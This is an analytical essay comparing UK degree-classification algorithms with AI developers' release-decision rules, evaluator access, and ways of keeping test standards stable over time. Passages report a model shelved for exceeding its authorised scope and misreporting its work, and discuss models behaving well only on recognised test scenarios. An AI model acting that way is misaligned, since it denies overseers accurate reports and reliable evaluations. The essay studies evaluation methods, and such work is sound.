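When both developers get the same verdict, Birch is about three times as likely as Alder to have a serious problem. Alder, being more open, was also more likely to get a bad report. If customers and ministers look only at verdicts, Alder therefore faces more than twice Birch's risk of bad publicity, and its managers may well want to offer Birch's terms next year.

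Nobody knows the detection rates, but evaluators could estimate them in part. A developer could plant a few known faults in its records, as in a calibration exercise, and see how many the evaluator finds under the agreed access. Without such a test, a regulator can at least refuse to treat the two reports as equal. It might allow Birch's evaluator to conclude only that it found no serious problem in the records it saw. Birch would need to open more records to get the broader verdict.

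The simplest way to make access comparable is to ask every developer for the same things. METR tried this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. But the companies had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed, so the published evidence could differ between companies even where METR's access had been the same.

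The arrangements of autumn 2026 have moved away from this. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should be ideal for comparing them, but it has studied the speed of research at one and is due to study misbehaviour in a single training run at the other. Even if both reports were favourable, they would cover different questions. A short list of common requirements would fix much of this: the same models (the most capable in internal use), the same kinds of record, a minimum number of interviews with staff whom the evaluator picks, and a published note of every request the developer refused. Each evaluator could also investigate whatever else it wanted.

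## Checking the rule that turns test results into a verdict

A student averages 62 in the second year of a British degree and 73 in the third. If the university weights the two years equally, the overall mark is 67.5, which is a 2:1. If it weights them 20:80, the mark is 70.8, which is a first. So if two universities differ only in this weighting, students with identical work can graduate with different classes of degree, even if external examiners have confirmed every mark.

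The weighting is part of the degree algorithm, which outsiders have rarely checked. In 2015 the Higher Education Academy's reviewers expressed a "clear concern" about algorithms, which affected students' results but lay "outside the scope of external examiner deliberations". The Office for Students quoted the passage ten years later. Little had changed by the time of the Quality Assurance Agency's 2022 review. Stott reports that universities had asked only a third of examiners to comment on algorithms, and that quality staff didn't think doing so was part of an examiner's role. Stott concludes that either the remit has to change or critics should stop blaming external examining for grade inflation.

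### The same students under four sets of rules

In September 2022 the Office for Students opened investigations into three universities where the share of firsts and 2:1s had jumped in a single year and stayed high. In November 2025 it reported that two of them, the University of West London and St Mary's University, Twickenham, had breached its rules in the past. It took no further action because both had already changed their algorithms. It found no breach at the third, Teesside University, but judged all three to be at increased risk of a future breach.

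The best evidence comes from the Office for Students' *University of West London compliance relating to assessment and awards*. The regulator applied four versions of the university's rules to the marks of 856 students from 2021–22. Better teaching or harder work couldn't explain any difference, because the marks were the same each time.

| Rules from | First or 2:1 | First |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 81.7% | 36.1% |
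| 2015–16 | 85.3% | 40.7% |
| 2021–22 | 84.3% | 39.3% |
| 2022–23 | 82.9% | 36.2% |

About 31 more of these students got a first or a 2:1 under the 2015–16 rules than would have under the previous rules. The university had begun ignoring each student's weakest 20 credits, a sixth of the year's work, in each of the second and third years. It also calculated two results, one from both years and one from the third year alone, and awarded the better.

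The regulator calls both of these steps "inherently inflationary", and the arithmetic supports this, since removing the lowest marks can't reduce an average and taking the better of two results can't reduce anyone's class. Changing the weights can raise or lower results, because a heavier final year helps students who improved and hurts those who declined. At West London, switching from 30:70 to equal weights moved the share of firsts and 2:1s only from 72.2% to 71.8%, before any adjustment for borderline students. Ignoring the weakest credits as well raised it to 80.6%.

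### Teesside and the problem with significance

Teesside University changed its rules for calculating degree classes in 2014–15, partly to replace discretion with a more transparent and consistent method. It began ignoring each student's weakest 20 credits in each year and added a third way to calculate the class. According to the Office for Students' *Teesside University compliance relating to assessment and awards*, 79.5% of a group of 1,550 students would have received a first or 2:1 under the old rules, compared with 81.4% under the new ones. The regulator did not find a breach, because the increase wasn't statistically significant.

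This reason is strange because an increase of 1.9 percentage points among 1,550 students is about 29 people, almost the same number as at West London. If the regulator treated the before and after figures as coming from separate groups of students, the usual test would find West London's increase just significant and Teesside's not significant. But both figures came from the same students with the same marks, so chance differences in who enrolled can't explain the increases. The small effect and the university's sensible purpose were better reasons for the regulator to be lenient.

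Teesside also shows why checking one step at a time isn't enough. In the calculation that used both years, ignoring the weakest credits raised the share of firsts and 2:1s by 7.1 percentage points. The complete set of rules raised it by only 1.9, because the old rules already gave many of the same students a higher class by another route.

Teesside had relied on external examiners to confirm that its degree classes were right. The regulator decided that this wasn't enough, because examiners mostly look at single modules.

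### How matching competitors raises everyone's results

Universities could end up with inflated grades without wanting them. In the 2015 review, about half of the senior quality officers who could answer said their university had changed its algorithm in the previous five years to avoid disadvantaging its students relative to those at similar institutions. West London had compared its rules with those of seven other universities and wanted to "bring student achievement within sector norms". But new rules could only change the students' degree classes, not their achievement.

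Each university's decision may look fair, but together the decisions keep pushing results up. Suppose five universities give a first or a 2:1 to 70%, 74%, 76%, 80% and 85% of their students. The average is 77%. If the three below it adjust their algorithms to match, the average rises to 79.2% and they are behind again. If universities below the average keep catching up and none comes down, all five will approach 85% without any student learning more. The Office for Students warns of an "inflationary spiral" of this kind. It wants universities to justify a new algorithm by their own students' work, and doesn't accept a comparison with other universities' results as evidence.

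### Can a generous rule be the fairer one?

Universities have reasonable arguments for flexible rules. Ignoring a weak result lets students try an unfamiliar subject without risking their degree, and stops one bad exam from outweighing two good years. Universities also told the regulator that ignoring weak results offsets capped marks. A student who fails a module and passes the resit usually gets only the pass mark, however well they did, and some groups of disadvantaged students have many more capped marks than others.

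A student with 63 in five modules and a capped 40 in the sixth averages 59.2, a 2:2. Without the capped mark, the average is 63, a 2:1. If the resit was worth 65, the 2:1 better describes what the student knows. However, a rule that drops the 40 also gives a 2:1 to someone who scraped 40 at the first attempt and never understood the module. A university that wants to help only the first student could change the cap instead.

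Dickinson (2025) argues in *Algorithms aren’t the problem. It’s the classification system they support* that different algorithms reflect different ideas of what a degree represents. One university may want to certify the level a student reached by the end, while another wants to record consistent performance across the course. Both approaches are defensible, but their results should not share a label that employers read as meaning the same thing.

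Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, objects that many universities use similar algorithms, and finds it hard to see why only the three under investigation should be at "increased risk". Teesside's own survey supports this, since 30 of the 56 institutions it looked at discounted some marks, and all 30 removed only the lowest. Kernohan also rejects the findings of past breaches, arguing that the current condition took effect after the universities had replaced the offending rules. The regulator answers that West London's old rules were still substantially in place for students graduating in 2021–22.

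In answers added in May 2026, the Office for Students' *Regulating student awards* explains that the two steps aren't banned but carry a high risk of breaking the regulator's rules. A university that wants to keep them needs evidence, preferably from looking at students' work, that the resulting degree classes reflect what students know. This is sensible, because whether a generous rule is fair depends on what the students who benefit from it can do.

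### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers also have rules for turning test results into a verdict, but their rules involve much more judgement than a degree algorithm does. The current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work of reaching a verdict as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff experts write a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards |
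| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Company leadership, which can approve or reject the recommendation |
| What the board does | Normally hears of the decision afterwards, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | A board committee oversees the decisions |
| Grounds for going ahead | An explanation of why the benefits justify the remaining risks | A judgement that safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks |

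The two companies have different grounds for going ahead. Anthropic's leaders weigh benefits openly, so they could accept a larger risk from a model they expected to do a great deal of good. OpenAI's wording refers only to risk, although the people deciding what counts as "sufficiently" minimized may well consider benefits too. One company could therefore release a model while the other held back a model with the same remaining risk, and both would have followed their own policies.

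A high score doesn't have to stop a release under either policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level for hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rule required stronger safeguards, and the company released the model that month. The verdict therefore depended mostly on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is harder to measure than hacking ability.

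Outside evaluators cover this step unevenly. None of the scopes OpenAI announced for its embedded evaluators clearly includes how leadership turns the findings into a decision. The evaluators could do excellent work on every test without ever checking that decision process.

In its policy, Anthropic goes further and asks external reviewers of a Risk Report to judge the reasoning and state where they disagree, as METR did in the reviews described earlier. But Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report with significant redactions covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its policy, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

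### When a rival moves first

Anthropic's May 2025 policy included what the company called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own.

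Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances. The developer that paused also can't do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

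Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on the competition:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

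Neither commitment applies in a close race where one competitor is careless, which is the case most people worry about. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but an evaluator can't check this statement of intent in advance.

OpenAI has a narrower exception. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

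These exceptions have some merit. Refusing to release a model may prevent very little harm if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, much as half the quality officers could each say that their students were at a disadvantage.

Suppose Alder's rule forbids releasing any model that would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by more than one in 1,000. Its new model would add three in 1,000, so it fails. Birch then releases a similar model with no safeguards. Most attackers can now use Birch's model, so releasing Alder's, with no change to the model or its safeguards, would add only 0.5 in 1,000, and it passes. If Alder and three other developers each release a model that adds 0.5 in 1,000, together they add two in 1,000, twice the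 limit each applied to itself.

OpenAI's third condition wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since each company could truthfully say that its own release added little. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic must at least explain how it compared itself with its competitors, and its board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where it thinks its own contribution is small.

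To keep verdicts comparable, each one should include this information, so that a customer or minister can tell "passed" from "passed because a competitor had already released something similar". A neutral evaluator should also check the claim about the competitor. Otherwise Alder is assessing both its own work and Birch's, and it gains from rating Birch's lower.

### Would another developer have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

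On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month, so the decision was probably expensive. The decision is good evidence that a developer's own rule can stop a release.

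It is much less clear that the same model would have failed elsewhere. Anthropic's closest threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such systems won't carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A model that sometimes exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is worrying, but this behaviour falls far short of such sabotage. Anthropic could argue that monitoring would catch it. Its written policy probably wouldn't have required the company to hold the model back, although its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could have chosen to.

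The answer also depends on what "the bar" was. Suppose the old model exceeded its authorised scope in 2% of test runs and the new one in 3%. These invented figures illustrate how three ordinary rules would treat the same result.

| Rule | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|
| It must do no worse than the developer's previous model | Fail |
| It must exceed its scope in fewer than 5% of runs | Pass |
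| Leaders must be satisfied that monitoring would catch serious cases | Depends on the leaders |

If a developer's previous model had a rate of 4%, the new one would pass even under the first rule, and the developer could advertise it as an improvement. A rule that compares each model with its predecessor is therefore strictest for the developer with the best record. It helps catch a decline within one company, but a shared standard also needs a fixed limit.

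A decision against release also doesn't settle whether the developer's staff may use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. A verdict should specify which stage it applies to, because a model unfit for customers could still do a lot of damage inside the company.

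### Reviewing the claims behind a decision

One remedy is to make the developer write out every claim that links the test results to the decision, so that an evaluator can challenge each one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that they have considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that the testers drew out the model's abilities adequately.

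Alder's decision on its hacking test would need at least five claims:

1. The model solved 30% of the puzzles.
2. The testers got close to the best it could do.
3. The puzzles require the same skills as breaking into a small firm's network.
4. A model that scores below 50% can't break into such a network without human help.
5. Releasing a model without that ability to everyone is safe enough.

Most evaluators work on the first three. The fourth and fifth make up the verdict rule, and an evaluator whose contract covers only testing might never see the reasons for them. A reviewer should ask where the 50% came from, whether Alder chose it before seeing the score, and what result would have led to a different decision. If nobody at Alder can describe such a result, the test did not influence the release.

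Barnett and Thiergart think many of the necessary assumptions can't currently be justified well. A regulator that insisted on strong evidence for all of them might have to stop most frontier development, while one that accepted whatever the developer could offer would get long documents that did little to improve safety. A workable compromise is to let a developer proceed with a weakly supported claim only if it states the weakness and adds a safeguard that would still work if the claim were false. For example, Alder could limit its first release to vetted customers.

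OpenAI has moved towards this kind of review. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants these documents eventually to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, and is still working on a framework for them. Apollo Research proposes that third parties examine a training run as a whole, including how the developer responded to warning signs. This would cover decisions that a test of the finished model can't, although Apollo intends to offer such assessments and so would benefit from demand for them.

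### Giving notice when the rule changes

The Office for Students now requires universities that award their own degrees to report any new algorithm that introduces one of the two inflationary steps, or that their modelling shows will produce more firsts or 2:1s. It also asked universities planning to keep either step from September 2026 to tell it by 31 July. Reporting prevents a university from making results more generous without anyone outside noticing, though it doesn't stop the university from adopting a bad rule.

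AI developers change their rules more often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It publishes a record of the changes and the reasons for them, which is better than most universities did before 2025. But it doesn't promise to publish a new version before the day it takes effect, and the record doesn't show which past decisions would have been different under the new rules.

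In the July version, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It reasoned that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is plausible, but some evaluators might have judged that the same facts crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. Thirty days' notice would have given them time to say so before the change took effect.

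OpenAI is about to make a larger change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote most of the original in 2023 and has good reasons to replace a document that old. Outsiders would benefit a great deal if it also published a list of the models whose verdicts the new version would change.

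### Re-running old results through the new rule

To make that list, a developer needs the method the regulator used at West London. The developer keeps its old test results, applies the new rule to them before adopting it, and counts the verdicts that change. Alder, for example, currently fails a model that scores 50% or more on either of two hacking tests. It proposes to fail a model only if its two scores average 50% or more.

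| Past model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | Pass | Pass |
| B | 30% | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| C | 55% | 30% | Fail | Pass |
| D | 45% | 52% | Fail | Pass |
| E | 70% | 60% | Fail | Fail |

Averaging the two scores turns two fails into passes here. It can't turn a pass into a fail, because an average is never higher than the larger of the two scores. Any rule that lets a good result cancel a bad one is lenient in the same way as dropping a student's lowest marks.

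Taking the most favourable of several results can be worse. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the limit on any one test, and the tests are independent. A rule that requires it to pass only one of three tests gives it a 49% chance of passing overall. Requiring it to pass all three reduces that chance to 0.8%. A reviewer can spot such rules without seeing any results, and could ask for special justification, as the regulator does.

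Re-running old results under a new rule shows that verdicts have changed but not which rule was right, and the old one may have been too strict. To settle that, someone has to examine models C and D and judge what they could really do, ideally in a calibration exercise. Old results may also lack tests for new dangers. And a developer can use re-running to find the rule that gives the answers it wants. West London did its own modelling in 2015 and used it to argue for the more generous algorithm. An outsider therefore needs to see the results before the developer adopts the rule.

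The method also needs a rule definite enough to apply mechanically. Universities have moved towards such rules, as Teesside did when it replaced discretion with fixed calculations. Anthropic moved away from them in October 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued, fairly, that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, but a reasoned case doesn't provide a fixed rule for turning old scores into a verdict.

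People can still apply a rule that a computer can't. An organiser could give 12 trained reviewers the files on ten past models, with the models' names removed, and have six reviewers use the old policy and six use the new one. If the first group would have stopped four models and the second only one, the new policy is probably more lenient. The groups could then swap policies and review a second set of files, which would help show whether one group was simply stricter.

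Developers could use the same exercise to compare their rules. Each would supply a few old files, and the people who make release decisions at each participating company would judge all the files under their own company's policy. A neutral organisation would hold the files and remove commercially sensitive details. If OpenAI contributed the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back, the exercise would show whether its competitors would have released the model.

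## Keeping the standard the same from one year to the next

Even if a developer publishes every change to its rules, a pass can come to mean less if the people or tests behind the verdict change. This is drift, a gradual change in what a verdict means while its name stays the same. The best-measured case of possible drift is the English first-class degree. Among UK students who started full-time at 142 universities and colleges, the share of graduates who got a first rose from 15.8% in 2010–11 to 37.7% in 2020–21, then fell to 28.8% by 2023–24, according to the Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026).

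The pandemic explains the peak but not most of the rise. The share of firsts had already reached 29.4% in 2018–19, before universities relaxed any rules because of Covid. It rose another 8.3 percentage points over the next two years and has since fallen by 8.9.

The fall may now be over. The regulator's series stops at 2023–24, but firsts rose one percentage point to 30% of first degrees across the whole UK in 2024–25, according to official figures quoted in Accommodation for Students' *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers*. These figures cover a wider group of students, so they can't simply extend the English series.

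### Predicting how many firsts there should be

A rise in firsts could mean that marking got easier or that students got better. To separate the two, the regulator treats 2010–11 as a fixed base. It uses individual records to estimate how a student's chance of a first in that year depended on entry grades, subject, age and university, then applies those estimates to later graduates.

In a simplified version, suppose a quarter of students in the base year had top school grades. Of these, 30% got firsts, as did 10% of everyone else, so 15% of all students got firsts. If half of a later year's students have top grades, the same marking should produce 20% firsts. If 32% actually get firsts, the other 12 percentage points are "unexplained".

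For 2023–24 the real calculation predicts 17.7%, against the 28.8% who got firsts. The gap is 11.1 points, or nearly 40% of all firsts. (The summary of the regulator's report gives 11.4 points, but its detailed results and the press statement both give 11.1.)

The result depends heavily on the base year. The regulator picked 2010–11 because firsts began rising by about two points a year then, after much smaller increases. Compared with 2018–19, when the unexplained share was 13.4 points, universities seem to have become slightly stricter, but nobody has shown that marking was right in either year.

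The calculation also relies on school grades meaning the same thing each year, and during the pandemic they probably didn't. After the government cancelled exams, teachers assessed their own pupils, and the first students affected graduated in 2022–23. Between 2021–22 and 2023–24 the predicted share of firsts rose from 15.5% to 17.7%, which accounts for about a third of the fall in unexplained firsts over those two years. If teachers' grades were generous, some of that fall came from drift in school grades rather than from any change in university marking.

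### What "unexplained" doesn't prove

The Office for Students acknowledges that better teaching could account for the unexplained firsts. Its press statement, *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, also lists changes to degree algorithms and assessment among the possible causes. The calculation can't be used to separate the effects of these causes.

The University of Buckingham has the highest unexplained share. The proportion of its students getting firsts rose from 17% in 2010–11 to 52% in 2023–24, and the regulator can't explain 73% of the later firsts. Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers ‘unexplained’, warns OfS* (2026) reports that Buckingham credits its small-group teaching. In the same article, Robertas Zubrickas, an economist at the University of Bath, suggests that changes in the make-up of classes and the spread of abilities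 could raise grades naturally. This is possible even if the average student is no better. If marks average 62, about 16% of students reach the 70 needed for a first when the standard deviation is 8, and about 21% do when it is 10.

Kernohan thinks the calculation is too simple for how the regulator uses it. It once included disability, ethnicity, sex and how many young people in a student's home area go to university, but the regulator dropped these in 2023 because they explained little. It also ignores auditions and portfolios. Goldsmiths, an arts-focused college that admits many students by portfolio, ranks highest for unexplained firsts and 2:1s. The regulator has also withdrawn the standard errors, which would show how precise the estimates are, because of a problem in calculating them.

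Kernohan's more serious objection is that the calculation assumes students with weak school grades will keep doing badly, so a university that learned to teach them better would look suspicious. The share of students getting firsts rose from 6.7% to 23.9% among those who arrived with three Ds at A-level, and from about 34% to 45% among those with at least three As. Either better support for weaker students or generous marking would produce this pattern.

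Differences between subjects provide a better clue. Pflanz's *Subject to change*, a November 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, finds that the share of firsts and 2:1s rose by more than 10 percentage points in computing, creative arts and applied sciences between 2015 and 2025, but by less than three in highly quantitative sciences. Subjects with the smallest rises had mostly kept traditional in-person exams. Top A-level grades, which also depend largely on such exams, rose more slowly than top degree classes.

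The subjects with the most exams did not share in the gains, which would be odd if better students or better teaching were the main cause. However, many of the subjects where top grades rose fastest had started with fewer of them, so part of the rise may be a correction. Coursework may also give students a fairer chance to show what they know. Some real drift in standards seems likely, but it probably accounts for much less than 40% of firsts.

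### A drift that examiners share

External examiners were in place throughout the rise. They couldn't have seen it clearly, because they compare one university's current work with another's.

Suppose every department in the country becomes half a mark more generous each year. After ten years, an essay that would have earned 66 gets 71 and becomes a first. An examiner from another department, whose marking has drifted by the same five marks, honestly reports that the two departments' standards match. Comparing universities shows only how they differ, so it cannot detect a change they all share.

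Bloxham and Price cite several studies in which markers judged work partly against other students' work, although official guidance requires fixed criteria. They also cite Sadler's point that drift in a standard is hard to detect when much of the standard is tacit. Calibration between judges doesn't solve this, because a group can agree this year on a standard that differs from last year's. AI evaluators could easily drift together too, especially if a handful of people examine every developer's models. A test result that alarmed them two years ago might seem ordinary once every new model produces it.

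Comparing standards across years requires old work to re-mark, which Dearing's 1997 proposal to archive students' scripts would have provided. An organiser could mix 50 essays from 2016 with 50 from 2026, retype them, remove names and dates, and ask today's markers to grade them all. If the old essays averaged 62 in 2016 and average 66 now, markers have become about four marks more generous. This comparison works as long as today's markers treat both sets alike. If the new essays also average 66, the rise in marks since 2016 is entirely due to generosity.

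The method has limits. Old essays don't cite recent research, so markers may recognise them and judge them harshly, and some courses will have changed too much for a fair comparison. The archive also has to go back far enough. The regulator expects universities to keep assessed work for five years, and an archive that short would miss most of a drift that lasted a decade.

An AI scheme can archive evaluators' evidence files and use them in the same way. It can also run this year's evaluation on a stored copy of an older model. A university can't do the same with a 2016 graduate, whose knowledge has changed since then.

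### Repeating questions or re-testing old models

An anchor is something held fixed so that results from different years can be compared on one scale. It can be a set of old questions that new candidates also answer, or a set of old candidates who also take the new test.

England's National Reference Test reuses questions to compare pupils' performance from one year to the next. Since 2017, a sample of pupils has taken it in English and maths each year, shortly before their main exams at 16. Most of the questions stay the same, and schools don't keep copies. If pupils do better on the same questions, the exams regulator has evidence that higher grades would reflect real improvement. But individual pupils get no result and have little reason to try, so a change in effort could look like a change in ability.

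Pflanz recommends something similar for universities, with tests for a sample of final-year students taking the same subject at different institutions. This would be a much better check than predicting degrees from school grades. But departments teach different things, so someone would have to decide what every history or chemistry student should know.

An evaluator can re-test older AI models instead. Suppose a developer replaces its hacking test with a harder one. It has kept two older models and runs them on both versions, under the same setup.

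| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model A | 40 | 25 |
| Stored model B | 60 | 45 |
| Limit (a model passes below this) | 50 | 35 |
| New model | 60 (estimated) | 45 |

Both stored models score 15 points lower on the new test, so the old limit of 50 corresponds to a new limit of 35. If the developer left the limit at 50, the new model would pass with 45, even though that score is equivalent to 60 on the old test, which would have been a fail. Someone who read only the published rule would see the same limit of 50 in both years.

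Two models aren't enough to check this conversion, because a straight line fits any two points. Suppose a third stored model scored 50 on the old test. The conversion predicts 35 on the new one, but the model scores 42. The right limit could then be anywhere from 35 to 42, and it would be unclear whether a new model that scored 38 should pass. A developer should run more reference models, particularly ones that scored near the limit, and decide in advance how to treat the uncertainty.

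Errors also build up when each test is linked only to the one before. If every link has an independent error of about two points, the typical error after nine links is 2 × √9, or six points. If every link is one point too lenient, the limit will be nine points too lenient by then. An evaluator can reduce this buildup by rerunning a few of the earliest questions or models every few versions.

### Putting many tests on one scale

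Few models take exactly the same tests. Item response theory, which examination boards have long used, can link tests through whatever overlap there is. In a common version, each candidate has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a that measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

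When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results.

Suppose model C takes two tests and solves 50% of the first and 27% of the second. If every question within a test is equally hard and a = 1, the second test is one unit harder. Model D takes only the second test and solves 50% of it. Its ability is therefore one unit above C's, and it should solve about 73% of the first test.

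Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this kind of method to whole benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report their models' scores. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so when Epoch introduced it in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

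Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A shared scale helps us spot this kind of jump, which would not show up on a single test if models were already close to its maximum score.

A safety limit based on the index would still need care, because a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. When all the scores are estimated together, one new set of results can shift many of them, and so can a change of method. With a limit of 165, Fable 5.1 would have passed on Lee's figure and failed on the later one. A rule based on the index should therefore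 name the edition it uses, and whoever publishes a new edition should recalculate the limit along with the scores.

A single number can also hide the ability that matters. Lee breaks the index down and finds that Astra led in mathematics, with a record 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A safety standard should link tests of one danger at a time, since a model that is strong in mathematics may be weak at hacking.

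The index is only as reliable as the benchmark results it uses. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently reviewed several benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed, while there was too little information to judge four others. Linking flawed benchmarks on one scale does not fix their flaws. Epoch has also changed the statistical method behind the index. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For a safety verdict, the uncertainty matters as much as the score, because a model with an estimated score of 164 may well have a true score above a limit of 165.

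### Human time as the fixed scale

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts, then finds how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty. Because the time horizon is in hours, METR can add harder tasks without changing the unit.

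The weakness appears when the tasks become too easy for the models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated how long many of those take humans instead of measuring it. If a developer's limit had been 24 hours, this result couldn't have shown whether the model exceeded it. The result barely showed that the model had improved on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours.

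METR released a new version on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

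Open-ended tasks have the same problem as the universities, because people have to judge the answers. If METR's staff become stricter markers over the next two years, a better model could get the same score as today's. METR could guard against this by keeping the current submissions and mixing some of them, without names or dates, into each later round of marking.

The human times also need to be measured the same way each year. A programmer with a good AI assistant may finish a task in six hours that used to take 12. If METR timed new testers who had such help, a model's 12-hour horizon would appear to drop to six hours even though the model had not gotten worse. The standard should specify who the experts are and which tools they may use, and keep both the same.

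### Worn-out tests and leaked questions

A model that scores near the maximum on a test of a dangerous ability is far over the limit. The risk is that the developer then writes a harder test and keeps the old limit. Suppose Alder's new model solves 38 of the company's 40 hacking puzzles. Alder could reasonably argue that the test is now too easy to be informative and write 40 harder puzzles. If the model solves 12 of those, it scores 30% and passes because the limit is still 50%, although it can do everything the old test was meant to detect. Alder should have to either show why the old result was a false alarm or convert the limit to an equivalent score on the new test.

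Evaluators can convert the limit from one version of a test to the next only while some models score in the middle of both. If the stored models all score near zero on the harder version, their results can't show how the two versions correspond. This period is short because models improve quickly. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could do doubled every four months. Cotra gives a slower long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year. Even at the slower rate, a test whose hardest tasks are twice as long as those the best model can do would last only a little over six months. Evaluators should therefore start building and linking the next version while the current one still works.

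If test questions leak, a model may have seen the answers in training. On a test of dangerous abilities, a leak usually raises the score, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That error is on the cautious side, but the leak also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a real fail. On a test of behaviour, a leak could make a dangerous model look safe, if the model learned to recognise the scenarios and behave well only in them.

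A stored model can help detect a leak. Suppose an evaluator has 100 old questions and writes 100 new ones. A stored model that finished training before the leak solves half of each set, so the two sets are about equally hard. A new model solves 80 of the old questions and 50 of the new ones. The new model most likely saw the old questions or very similar ones, and the evaluator should stop using them as an anchor.

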